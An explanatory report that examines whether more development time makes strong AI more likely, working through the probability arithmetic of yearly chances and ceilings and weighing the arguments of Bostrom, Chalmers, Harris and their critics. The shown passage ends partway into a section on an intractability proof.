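# Does more development time make strong AI more likely?

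## What the claim says and what it leaves open

Strong AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began at Dartmouth in 1956, and people have argued for nearly as long about when, or whether, anyone will succeed.

A common argument holds that even if nobody can say when strong AI will come, the chance that somebody builds it grows with the time allowed, so over several centuries it becomes close to certain. Critics object that this assumes that progress will continue and that continued progress ends in strong AI, and that nobody has shown either. Some go further and say that no amount of time may be enough. Others think the chance is highest now and will fall later. Some of the disagreement is factual, but some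 arises because people mean different things by "more time makes it more likely", and writing down the probabilities mostly resolves that part.

### Which strong AI

"Strong AI" also has an older meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that the computer is only a powerful tool for studying the mind. Searle rejected the strong view, but his objection was not about performance. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces answers as good as a native speaker's. For Searle, a machine could therefore do every task a person can do and still understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the thought experiment and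 the many replies to it. This report uses "strong AI" in the performance sense because the argument about time concerns what machines can do.

Even with that meaning, definitions vary in how much they require. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also requires that the programs do the work for no more money than a human would cost. A definition that drops such conditions, or requires "many tasks" instead of "virtually any", would be met sooner and may already have been met. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. He also distinguishes generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general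 but barely articulate.

This is why the question was still open in December 2026, after a year in which AI systems did things that many people had expected to take decades. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model that September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a system operates a computer. In November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, but human researchers still set the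 agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

For a demanding definition of AGI, the most important gap is probably between well-defined tasks and whole jobs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin reviewed the evidence and found that models could finish software tasks that take a professional a full day but struggled to run a small business. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas, dealt with the Swedish authorities and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Newer models have come out since, and the gap may well have narrowed. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who reserves the term AGI for human-level cognition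 across a broad range of abilities, still placed it two to three years away in the interview that Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The effect of more development time therefore remains an open question, except under looser definitions that existing AI already meets.

### Four claims in one sentence

A person who says that strong AI becomes more likely with time may mean any of the following:

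- The cumulative probability cannot fall as the date moves later. (The cumulative probability is the probability that someone has built strong AI by a given year.)
- The cumulative probability rises towards one.
- The yearly chance rises. (The yearly chance is the probability that someone builds strong AI in a given year if nobody has built it before. Statisticians call it the hazard rate.)
- If strong AI has not arrived by some date, it is still likely to arrive soon after.

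Only the claim that the cumulative probability cannot fall over time is true by definition. If someone builds strong AI by 2040, then someone has built it by 2050, so the probability for 2050 must be at least as large as the probability for 2040. This holds even for a person who thinks strong AI is impossible and puts both probabilities at zero. It is equally true of perpetual motion machines, so it provides little information about AI.

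The claim also applies only to what one person believes at one moment. New evidence can change that person's probabilities for every date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* includes a graph of forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, where the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Setbacks could lengthen it again, and a forecaster's new probability of AGI by 2050 might then be lower than last year's probability of AGI by 2040, without contradicting the claim.

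The claim that the cumulative probability rises towards one is much stronger, because it rules out a lower ceiling, a value that the probability approaches but never passes. The probability could rise every year forever and level off towards 40%. "The chance keeps growing" describes both that case and a rise towards certainty, so it is easy to confuse the two.

People who point to accelerating progress usually have another quantity in mind, the yearly chance of success. They think success is more likely in 2030 than it was in 2020. They may be right, but success can be certain in the long run without a rising yearly chance (a constant one is enough), and a rise over some stretch of years does not guarantee it. Davidson looked at models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence to reach AGI. In those models, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is very low in the early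 years, when many steps almost certainly remain. It then climbs to a peak and slowly declines, because a long run without success is a reason to suspect that the remaining steps are hard.

The claim that strong AI will arrive "soon after" a missed date is the one that matters to people planning for a world in which the optimistic forecasts have failed. It does not follow from a high cumulative probability, because strong AI could be likely to come early and still take a long time if it does not. Wiblin, for example, thinks fully automated AI research could plausibly become possible in 2028, but he expects progress to slow after about 2030 if AGI has not come by then. He expects that the AI industry will by then use so much of the world's chip supply that it can no longer grow by diverting chips from phones and games.

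### The arithmetic

The yearly chances fix the cumulative probability. For strong AI to be still missing after some number of years, every one of those years must have failed to produce it. So one multiplies together the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one:

cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the yearly chance in the first year, h₂ the yearly chance in the second, and so on up to year n.

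Davidson gives a worked example using Laplace's rule, a classical way to estimate the chance of an event from its record so far. After 64 years of AI research without AGI, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/66. If that year also passes without AGI, the chance for the following year is 1/67, and so on. The probability of sixteen more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 0.8, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson does not accept this figure, because the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year, which is far too high. But the calculation works the same way for any set of yearly chances.

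Three invented cases show how much depends on them. The numbers are there for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts.

Suppose first that the yearly chance of strong AI is 2% and stays there. The cumulative probability is then 18% after 10 years, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100, and it passes 99% after 228 years. The argument from time assumes a constant yearly chance like this, and it is sound if that assumption holds. The first decade adds 18 percentage points and the tenth adds only 3, because strong AI would probably have arrived by then, not because progress has slowed.

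Suppose the yearly chance of developing strong AI starts at 2% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, to 1.9%, then 1.805%, and so on. No ban or disaster ends the research, and the yearly chance never reaches zero. Yet the cumulative probability never passes about 33%, and waiting a thousand years adds almost nothing to the probability reached after the first hundred.

The last case returns to a constant 2% but adds a 30% probability that strong AI is impossible. The 2% then applies only if strong AI can be built, and the total probability can never exceed 70%. Davidson's own settings similarly start with a 10% to 20% probability that AGI is impossible.

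| Assumption | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Ceiling | Chance in the next 10 years, after 50 years without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% a year | 18% | 64% | 87% | None below 100% | 18% |
| 2%, shrinking by 5% of itself each year | 15% | 31% | 33% | About 33% | About 1% |
| Constant 2%, with a 30% probability that strong AI is impossible | 13% | 45% | 61% | 70% | 8% |

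The three assumptions lead to roughly the same forecast for the next ten years, so agreement among forecasters about that period is weak evidence that they agree about the next two hundred.

The last column bears on whether strong AI would come soon after a missed date. With a constant 2% chance each year, success in the next decade is as likely after fifty failed years as it was at the start. The 87% in the table is the chance of success by year 100 as judged from the start; after fifty failed years, the chance of success in the next fifty is 64%. With the shrinking chance, hardly any chance of success remains. If strong AI might be impossible, the decline comes from learning. Probabilities of this kind are reasonable degrees of belief, as Davidson says of his own, and each failed year slightly raises the probability that strong AI is impossible, from 30% at the start to 54% after fifty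 years and 76% after a hundred. A sensible observer's estimate of the yearly chance of success therefore falls from 1.4% to about 0.5% over the century, although nothing about the research has changed.

If no single year is certain to bring success, the cumulative probability of success approaches one if and only if the sum of the yearly chances, S, grows without limit. The probability of failing in every year is at most e^(−S), where e is the constant 2.718…, so it falls towards zero as S grows. If S settles at a finite value, some probability of permanent failure remains. A constant chance of 2% a year makes S grow without limit. Chances of 2%, 1.9%, 1.805% and so on never add up to more than 0.4, and e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, which gives the 33% ceiling.

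A falling yearly chance puts a ceiling below one on the cumulative probability only if it falls fast enough. Laplace's yearly chances of 1/66, 1/67, 1/68 and so on fall towards zero so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the cumulative probability approaches one. However, it takes 65 years to reach 50% and more than 6,000 to reach 99%. Even with a constant yearly chance of 0.1%, reaching 99% takes about 4,600 years. In the popular form of the argument, strong AI is nearly certain within centuries. That requires the yearly chances to be reasonably large and stay so, in addition to having a sum without limit.

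### More years or more work

"More time" is also ambiguous. It can mean more years of research with no drop in effort, or the same amount of research spread over more years. The argument that time makes strong AI likely is about the first, since extra years help mainly through the extra work people do in them.

Suppose the chance of achieving strong AI depends only on the work done, and a year at full effort carries a 2% chance. If funders halve the effort, a century includes only fifty years' worth of full-effort work, and the cumulative probability at its end is 64% instead of 87%. If they stretch a fixed amount of work over twice as many years, the longer schedule does not raise the probability. Extra years would help if progress also depended on time itself, for instance because researchers could borrow tools that other fields had developed in the meantime, and most people would grant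 that this happens to some extent.

Davidson's model makes this choice explicit. It treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and the user decides what counts as a trial. If a trial is a calendar year, Davidson's central inputs give a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. If it is a fixed percentage rise in the total number of researcher-years so far, the probability is 8%, and if it is a fixed percentage rise in the compute (the amount of calculation) used for the largest AI systems, the probability is 15%. The results differ largely because Davidson, writing in 2021, expected staff and compute to grow quickly, so the second and third definitions give more trials over the same period.

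These percentage definitions also change what "undiminished effort" has to mean. If the number of researchers stays constant, each year adds a smaller percentage to all the work done before it, so trials continue but become less frequent. The condition is stricter when trials are defined by compute, because no more trials take place if the largest systems stop getting larger, however many years pass and however much work laboratories do.

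## The view that enough time makes strong AI nearly certain

People who hold this view don't have to predict a date, because they think the outcome is easier to predict than its timing. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) compares the distant future to a journey. People may not know where a traveller will be after one hour but still know that she will have arrived after five. Bostrom makes this argument about technology in general, and later writers have applied it to AI.

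### If research continues

Bostrom's main premise, which he calls the technological completion conjecture, is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics and with material constraints, whether or not anyone knows how to build it.

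He illustrates the idea with people pouring sand into a large box. The box represents all the capabilities that technology could provide, and the sand represents research effort. How people pour the sand determines where piles form and how quickly, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Even if nobody works directly on some capability, research in other fields may open an indirect route to it, or better instruments and general understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Funding decisions therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones people eventually have.

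Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would not produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent worldwide ban on strong AI research would be an example.

The picture works only if the amount of sand poured each year does not shrink too fast. If people poured half as much each year as the year before, they could pour forever and still leave most of the box empty.

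Bostrom asks people who doubt that a technology will ever arrive whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will come soon, and whether they would still doubt it given 200 years, or 10,000. He argues that if a technology is difficult only because it requires many hard steps, we should expect a long wait, not permanent failure. In his view, people could eventually meet any challenge that divides into a sequence of individually feasible steps.

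A hypothetical example shows why this view is plausible. Suppose strong AI needs twenty breakthroughs, one after another, and each year of work has a 10% chance of producing the next one. Success is then slightly more likely than not within 200 years and about 98% likely within 300. If strong AI needs forty breakthroughs, the expected wait doubles, but the probability of success still approaches one over time.

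This argument depends on each step toward strong AI being "individually feasible". If each step has a fixed chance of success every year, eventual success is nearly certain. It is unclear whether the road to strong AI consists of such steps. Bostrom describes a case in which it would not, because strong AI would require enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors, and people could not reach them by trial and error or by testing the parts separately. They would then have no series of smaller successes to build on.

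He thinks such a barrier is unlikely to hold humanity back in general, because it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once. That reply is weaker for strong AI alone, since a breakthrough in biotechnology might extend life even if AI failed, but it would not produce strong AI. However, the error-intolerant case does not describe AI research well so far, because researchers have made progress through much trial and error, and many of their partly successful systems have been useful.

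### Four futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-term prospects into four families of scenarios:

- **Extinction.** Humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilisation falls and recovers again and again, without ever getting far beyond its present level.
- **Plateau.** Technology stays near today's level, or rises well above it and then levels off for good.
- **Posthumanity.** Technological or economic development changes the human condition radically.

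Bostrom argues that humanity is less likely to remain in recurrent collapse or on a plateau the longer the period considered. A plateau at the present level would mean that humanity had reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change. If the world economy kept growing at the pace of the half century before he wrote, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100. A plateau at a higher level is less odd, but something would have to cause it. Bostrom considers physical limits, sheer difficulty and a worldwide decision to give up further development, and finds each explanation hard to sustain. He grants that a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, for instance under a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers.

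Recurrent collapse needs a finely balanced cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to exterminate the species. Bostrom adds that if each cycle has some chance of leading to posthumanity or extinction, the pattern eventually ends with probability one unless that chance shrinks to zero fast enough over successive cycles.

The proviso is the rule about adding yearly chances, applied to cycles instead of years. Two invented sequences show why it is hard to tell from the early cycles whether the total has a limit. In one, the chance of a breakout halves each cycle, from 3% to 1.5% to 0.75% and so on. The total never exceeds 6%, and there is a 94% chance that the cycles never end. In the other, the chance is 3% divided by the number of the cycle, which gives 3%, 1.5%, 1%, 0.75% and so on. This total grows without limit, so a breakout is certain in the end, though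 the chance that one has happened takes billions of cycles to reach 50%. An observer who had seen only the first two cycles could not tell the sequences apart, because their chances are the same up to that point.

The cycle can also end in extinction. Suppose each cycle has a 3% chance of leading to posthumanity and a 1% chance of ending in extinction. The pattern is then certain to end, but the probability of posthumanity never exceeds 75%. Bostrom himself thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He defines such a disaster as an event that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its future. Part of that 25% may come from disasters caused by strong AI, which would happen too late to prevent it from being built. The rest lowers the maximum probability that strong AI is ever built.

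Even a sound argument that humanity will become posthuman would not show that it will build strong AI, because Bostrom defines a posthuman condition broadly. A life expectancy above 500 years or a population above a trillion would qualify. Humanity might meet the definition through medicine or biological enhancement without ever building a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task. The completion conjecture does apply directly to strong AI, provided that strong AI is possible, but Bostrom offers it as a conjecture and allows that it may have exceptions. He also says that he is not concerned with timescales at this point in the argument, and writes of periods as long as tens of thousands of years. People who cite him for the claim that strong AI is nearly certain within a few centuries therefore need a separate argument for that timescale.

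### Brains and evolution as precedents

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a timescale in *The Singularity*, which is about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines more intelligent than humans would design still more intelligent machines, and so on. He argues that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His first premise, the only one that concerns the question here, is that there will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.

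Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose this figure to be cautious, since earlier writers had spoken of decades. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It may be situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, or motivational, such as a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. He does not try to rule any of them out, and says that no one could do so from considerations internal to AI.

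His premise is therefore conditional, and a person could accept it and still expect strong AI never to arrive. According to Brown's *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz took a similar position in a seminar on the paper. Prinz thought human extinction was more likely than an intelligence explosion, and listed a pandemic and a science experiment gone wrong among the possible causes. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that people may or may not destroy themselves, and that he was content with the conditional conclusion.

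To support the premise, he first offers the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Humans will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Chalmers points out that every organ of the body appears to be one, and he sees little evidence that the brain is an exception. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which makes the third premise easy to accept. Searle's objection therefore does not apply to that premise, because the argument does not require understanding. Some philosophers reject the first or second premise, and their reasons are part of the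 case that strong AI may be impossible.

The second premise contains the claim about time, and two arguments of unequal strength support it. The first is that if a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, it can in principle simulate a brain. This shows that emulation is possible, but not when it will happen. For "before long", Chalmers relies on science's record of gradually improving both its understanding of biological machines and its ability to simulate them. He sees no limit to such progress. Here he infers future progress from past progress, and critics of the argument from time want a justification for that inference.

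When a commentator objected that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers gave a rough schedule. He thought scientists would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the ways these change by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside the cells and for the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings, which would finish the work around 2300. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science, but he considered them reasonable.

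The schedule matters because it does not depend on the success of any particular approach to AI. Even if every attempt to design intelligence failed, scientists could still copy the brain and measure how much of it they had copied. Anyone who claims that strong AI is out of reach would therefore have to explain why detailed knowledge of the brain could never be enough, or why people would never acquire it.

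Chalmers also argues from evolution. He reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, humans can too, before long. People have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to get the same result much faster. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it.

One weakness is that evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Chalmers says humans need not repeat that history, only find some process that leads to a similar result. But he admits that he has no decisive argument that such a process is within reach in the next few centuries.

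In a joint commentary, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, raised another weakness, which is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion. Everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would still live on a planet where it had, just as they would if success were common. So the fact that evolution produced humans is weak evidence that the task is easy. Chalmers partly answered this by noting that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in other animals, such as octopuses, and that this kind of observer effect does not cancel that evidence. He also had some sympathy for the principle that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which would support the view that intelligence evolves easily. He nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary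 role and relied mainly on emulation.

Neither argument shows which method will succeed. Chalmers lists machine learning as another possibility, and doubts that programmers will create strong AI by writing its program directly. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, so the most impressive progress since he wrote has come by a different route from the one his main argument depends on. This doesn't weaken the argument, because one successful route is enough.

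### The record of disappointment

Chalmers acknowledges that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date". The pioneers of a method repeatedly made optimistic predictions, and disappointment followed. Many of those predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, and he concludes that their failure should significantly change our prior beliefs. He still thinks the balance of considerations distinctly favours the view that AI will eventually be possible.

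Bostrom found a similar pattern in predictions about machines that surpass humans. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before 2000. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, by 2045. Each prediction put the event thirty to forty years away, so the predicted date became later by about one year per year.

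The argument's long timescale protects it from this record. When one commentator objected that existing AI was far from human level, Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on forecasts of years or decades but did little to undermine a forecast of centuries. He is right that the evidence is weaker against the longer forecast. But no one alive can see a forecast of centuries fail, so experience also gives it little support, and the case for it has to rest almost entirely on the argument's premises.

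Chalmers's own estimates were more modest than his conclusion may suggest. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If Hassabis's late 2026 forecast of two to three years is correct, human-level AI will arrive about a decade before 2040, when Chalmers's three decades end.

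Chalmers's estimate of a one-half probability by 2100 is compatible with near certainty within centuries but does not imply it, because that depends on what happens after 2100. A constant yearly chance of about 0.77% gives 50% over the 90 years to 2100. If that chance continued, the cumulative probability would reach 90% after 300 years and 99% after about 600. Chalmers cannot have had exactly this in mind, since he considered the early decades less promising than the later ones. A rising yearly chance would shorten the wait, while a permanent defeater would stop the cumulative probability from increasing any further.

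### Whether the pace matters

The most confident version comes from the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. In a 2016 TED talk, Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told people who doubted that superintelligent AI was possible, or inevitable, that they must reject at least one of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
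- People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
- Humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence.

Strong AI needs only the first two of these, since the last concerns machines that surpass humans. Harris defends the first much as Chalmers defends the emulation argument. He argues that brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, so matter can have it. He defends the second by arguing that intelligence is our most valuable resource and that people want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, so they will keep improving their machines if they can.

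He also asks his audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, progress in building intelligent machines stops for good. Behind the second, it continues, and people eventually build machines smarter than themselves. Harris thinks that only a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation as we know it, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, could stop progress for good.

This leaves out the possibility that people choose to stop, which Chalmers took more seriously than disaster. Harris says that there is "no brake to pull". There may be none now, but the argument concerns centuries, and institutions can change a good deal in that time. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, writes that anyone who accepts the three assumptions can recognise superintelligent AI as inevitable. That is a fair summary of the talk, but much of the inevitability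 comes from the assumption that people will keep improving their machines, which already rules out anything that might end the work.

Harris also claims that the rate of progress does not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". He says that people just need to keep going, and that neither Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) nor any other exponential trend has to continue.

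The view that strong AI will eventually arrive is correct only if yearly gains do not shrink too quickly. Suppose strong AI is 100 units of progress away. At one unit a year, the work takes a century, and at a hundredth of a unit a year, it takes 10,000 years, but it is finished in both cases. If the gains are instead one unit, then a half, then a quarter, and so on, there is progress every year but the total never exceeds two units. Harris gives no reason to rule this out. If the claim is that strong AI will arrive within centuries, the rate of progress also matters.

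Chalmers treated the same point more carefully in arguing that machines beyond human level would lead to far greater intelligence. He required each generation of machines to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions excluded such a series, but granted that one could still question whether the required generations would appear. Harris's argument needs a similar condition for progress up to human level.

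It also matters what people keep improving. In an earlier essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) wrote that humanity need only continue to produce better computers. If Chalmers was right that the bottleneck was software, that would not be enough, since faster machines do not by themselves supply missing algorithms. The talk avoids this problem by including better software as well as better hardware, but the argument then depends on the further assumption that these improvements bring strong AI closer.

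### Objections that the argument is too weak or too vague

Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries. By his count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged his premises in detail. The economist Robin Hanson agreed with the main prediction but complained that it hardly needed an argument.

Hanson argued that a simple continuation of history would lead to vastly greater intelligence. Average IQ scores had risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture and the economy had added much more to what people could do together. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points a decade, scores would rise 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive now, but it would not put them as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. By Hanson's account, cultural growth had taken about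 100,000 years to produce a gain of that size.

Chalmers added that Hanson gave no argument for expecting the same gain within centuries. That seems unfair, since Hanson pointed to earlier accelerations. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and about every thousand years among farmers, and that the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years in the industrial era. Another jump of that kind could begin within a century or so and cut the doubling time to a few months, though two past jumps are a small basis for predicting a third.

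The exchange settles less about strong AI than either side might hope. Hanson measured the total capacity of a civilisation, including its people, machines and institutions. That capacity could grow enormously without any machine that does virtually every cognitive task, and Bostrom's posthumanity could also come about without one. If history supports the argument from time, it does so mainly by suggesting that people will keep inventing things, but it does not show that strong AI will be one of them.

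The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York, thought it too vague to assess. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI or its more intelligent successors, that nobody had a good measure of intelligence, and that the whole argument relied on extrapolating the growth of computing power. He also thought the qualifier "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something else prevents it.

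The published article contains definitions, even if the talk did not. Chalmers defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average human. For people who reject any single measure of intelligence, he offers a version of his argument based on particular capacities that can be compared between systems, such as the ability to program. An intelligence explosion then requires a capacity that improves the ability to create systems with still more of it, together with other abilities that grow alongside it. This report's definition of strong AI raises less difficulty because it refers to tasks, and one can check whether a machine does a task without first deciding what intelligence is.

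The complaint that the argument relies on extrapolation is largely mistaken. Brown, who had also been at the talk, replied that the argument rested on evolution and on the idea that people could do at least as well as a blind process. In the article, Chalmers says outright that hardware trends are a poor guide. But his premise that humans will be able to emulate a brain before long relies on the general progress of science, so the argument still involves some extrapolation.

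Chalmers has a good answer to the charge that his exception for defeaters makes his claim trivial. He does not count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater. If strong AI turned out to be beyond human ability, his premise would be false, with no defeater involved. He concedes that the line between a defeater and a lack of ability is blurry in places. A permanent shortage of energy or chips could count as an unfavourable circumstance that stops capable people, or as a sign that they were never capable. His conclusion would hold only under the first description, although the world would be the same under both. An estimate of the probability of strong AI has to include such shortages either way.

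### The premises that carry the weight

Behind the differences between these authors are three premises, and near certainty requires confidence in all of them together.

- **Strong AI is possible, and humans can find a way to build it.** The example of the brain supports this more strongly than anything else in the argument. Any doubt about it lowers the ceiling.
- **Effort continues.** Neither a disaster nor a decision ends the work for good. An interruption of a hundred years only delays the result if people later resume. Harris assumes that they will keep going, Chalmers makes his conclusion conditional on it, and Bostrom builds it into the conjecture.
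- **Progress does not shrink away.** The yearly chances of success must not fall too fast. The authors give the least direct evidence for this premise. Past progress and the value of intelligence are reasons to expect people to keep trying, but people can try just as hard every year and get a little less for it each time.

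## The view that no amount of time may be enough

More time helps only if there is a real chance of success. If strong AI is impossible, the yearly chance is always zero, and the cumulative probability is still zero after a thousand years of work. Extreme difficulty has almost the same effect. Suppose strong AI is possible, but researchers have only a one-in-a-million chance of building it each year. The cumulative probability then approaches one, but it is only about 0.1% after a thousand years and takes 4.6 million years to reach 99%.

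Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several arguments that strong AI is impossible or hopelessly difficult. Most of these arguments, even if right, would rule out only one kind of machine or one way of building it.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. The theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. If a formal system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and strong enough for simple arithmetic, then it contains a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved this formula, the formula would be false, but Lucas assumes that a consistent system proves only truths. So the system cannot prove the formula, and the formula is true because that is what it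 states.

In a passage reproduced in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), Lucas adds that any machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". By his argument, for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine cannot produce but a person can see.

Lucas's argument is weakest in assuming that a person can see that the formula is true. The formula is true only if the system is consistent, and nobody could check by inspection whether a program as complicated as a human mind is consistent. A machine can also reason that its own formula is true if it is consistent, and a person can conclude no more than that. People contradict themselves and make mistakes, and a machine that guesses and errs as they do is not limited to what follows from a fixed set of axioms. Even if Lucas were right, the machine would fail only to recognise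 the truth of one peculiar kind of formula, and could still do virtually any cognitive task.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in the 1990s. He holds that the brain is not an algorithmic system in the ordinary sense, because it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that strong AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, so if it uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses them too. The evolutionary argument supports this reply, since evolution made brains out of ordinary matter.

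Selmer Bringsjord raised a similar objection in the symposium on Chalmers's article. He argued that people belong to a more powerful class of systems than any ordinary computer, so AI confined to the computers' class could never reach human level. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that people belong to a more powerful class. He added that if nature contains non-computable processes, an ordinary AI that could observe and manipulate them might direct the building of a machine that used them.

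These replies defend the possibility of strong AI but not any particular schedule. If Penrose is right, better conventional computers alone would not bring strong AI closer. The yearly chance of achieving it would stay near zero until somebody discovered the relevant physics and learned to engineer with it, which could take centuries.

### Rules, bodies and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that human skill consists in a trained sense of what matters in a situation, not in following rules. People mostly cannot put this sense into words. A driver, for example, knows to keep a safe distance, but what counts as safe depends on rain, traffic and any cyclist ahead. Rules for those cases would need further rules about when to apply them.

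Dreyfus was criticizing programs built from explicit facts and rules, and his argument against them has held up well. But Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work mechanically through "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in a neural network. A network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its many connections, and no programmer writes it down as rules. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. They run on computers that follow rules of arithmetic, but Dreyfus objected to rules about the world. Evolution also produced skilled animals without anyone writing such rules.

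Other critics think that AI leaves out the body and its surroundings. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the opening article of the symposium, summarises two of them. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that the brain is non-computational, and that replacing its neurons with artificial ones is plausible as a concept but meaningless in reality. Francis Heylighen, an AI researcher, held that the brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its environment. Chalmers answers that engineers can give an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. Having to do either would raise the cost and lengthen the wait, but it gives no reason to expect permanent failure.

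An objection from dualism would be more damaging if it were true. If part of the mind is not physical, influences what people do, and cannot be copied or created by anyone, then human-level AI might be impossible by any method. The evolutionary precedent would not persuade someone who believes this, because they will deny that evolution produced intelligence by physical means alone. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this one but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

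In his Chinese room argument, by contrast, Searle denies only that the machine understands. Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to think that strong AI is less likely to be built.

### A proof about learning from human behaviour

A newer argument is that even if human thought is a form of computation and an algorithm for it exists, finding that algorithm is intractable. This means roughly that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that it becomes infeasible. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof of this claim.

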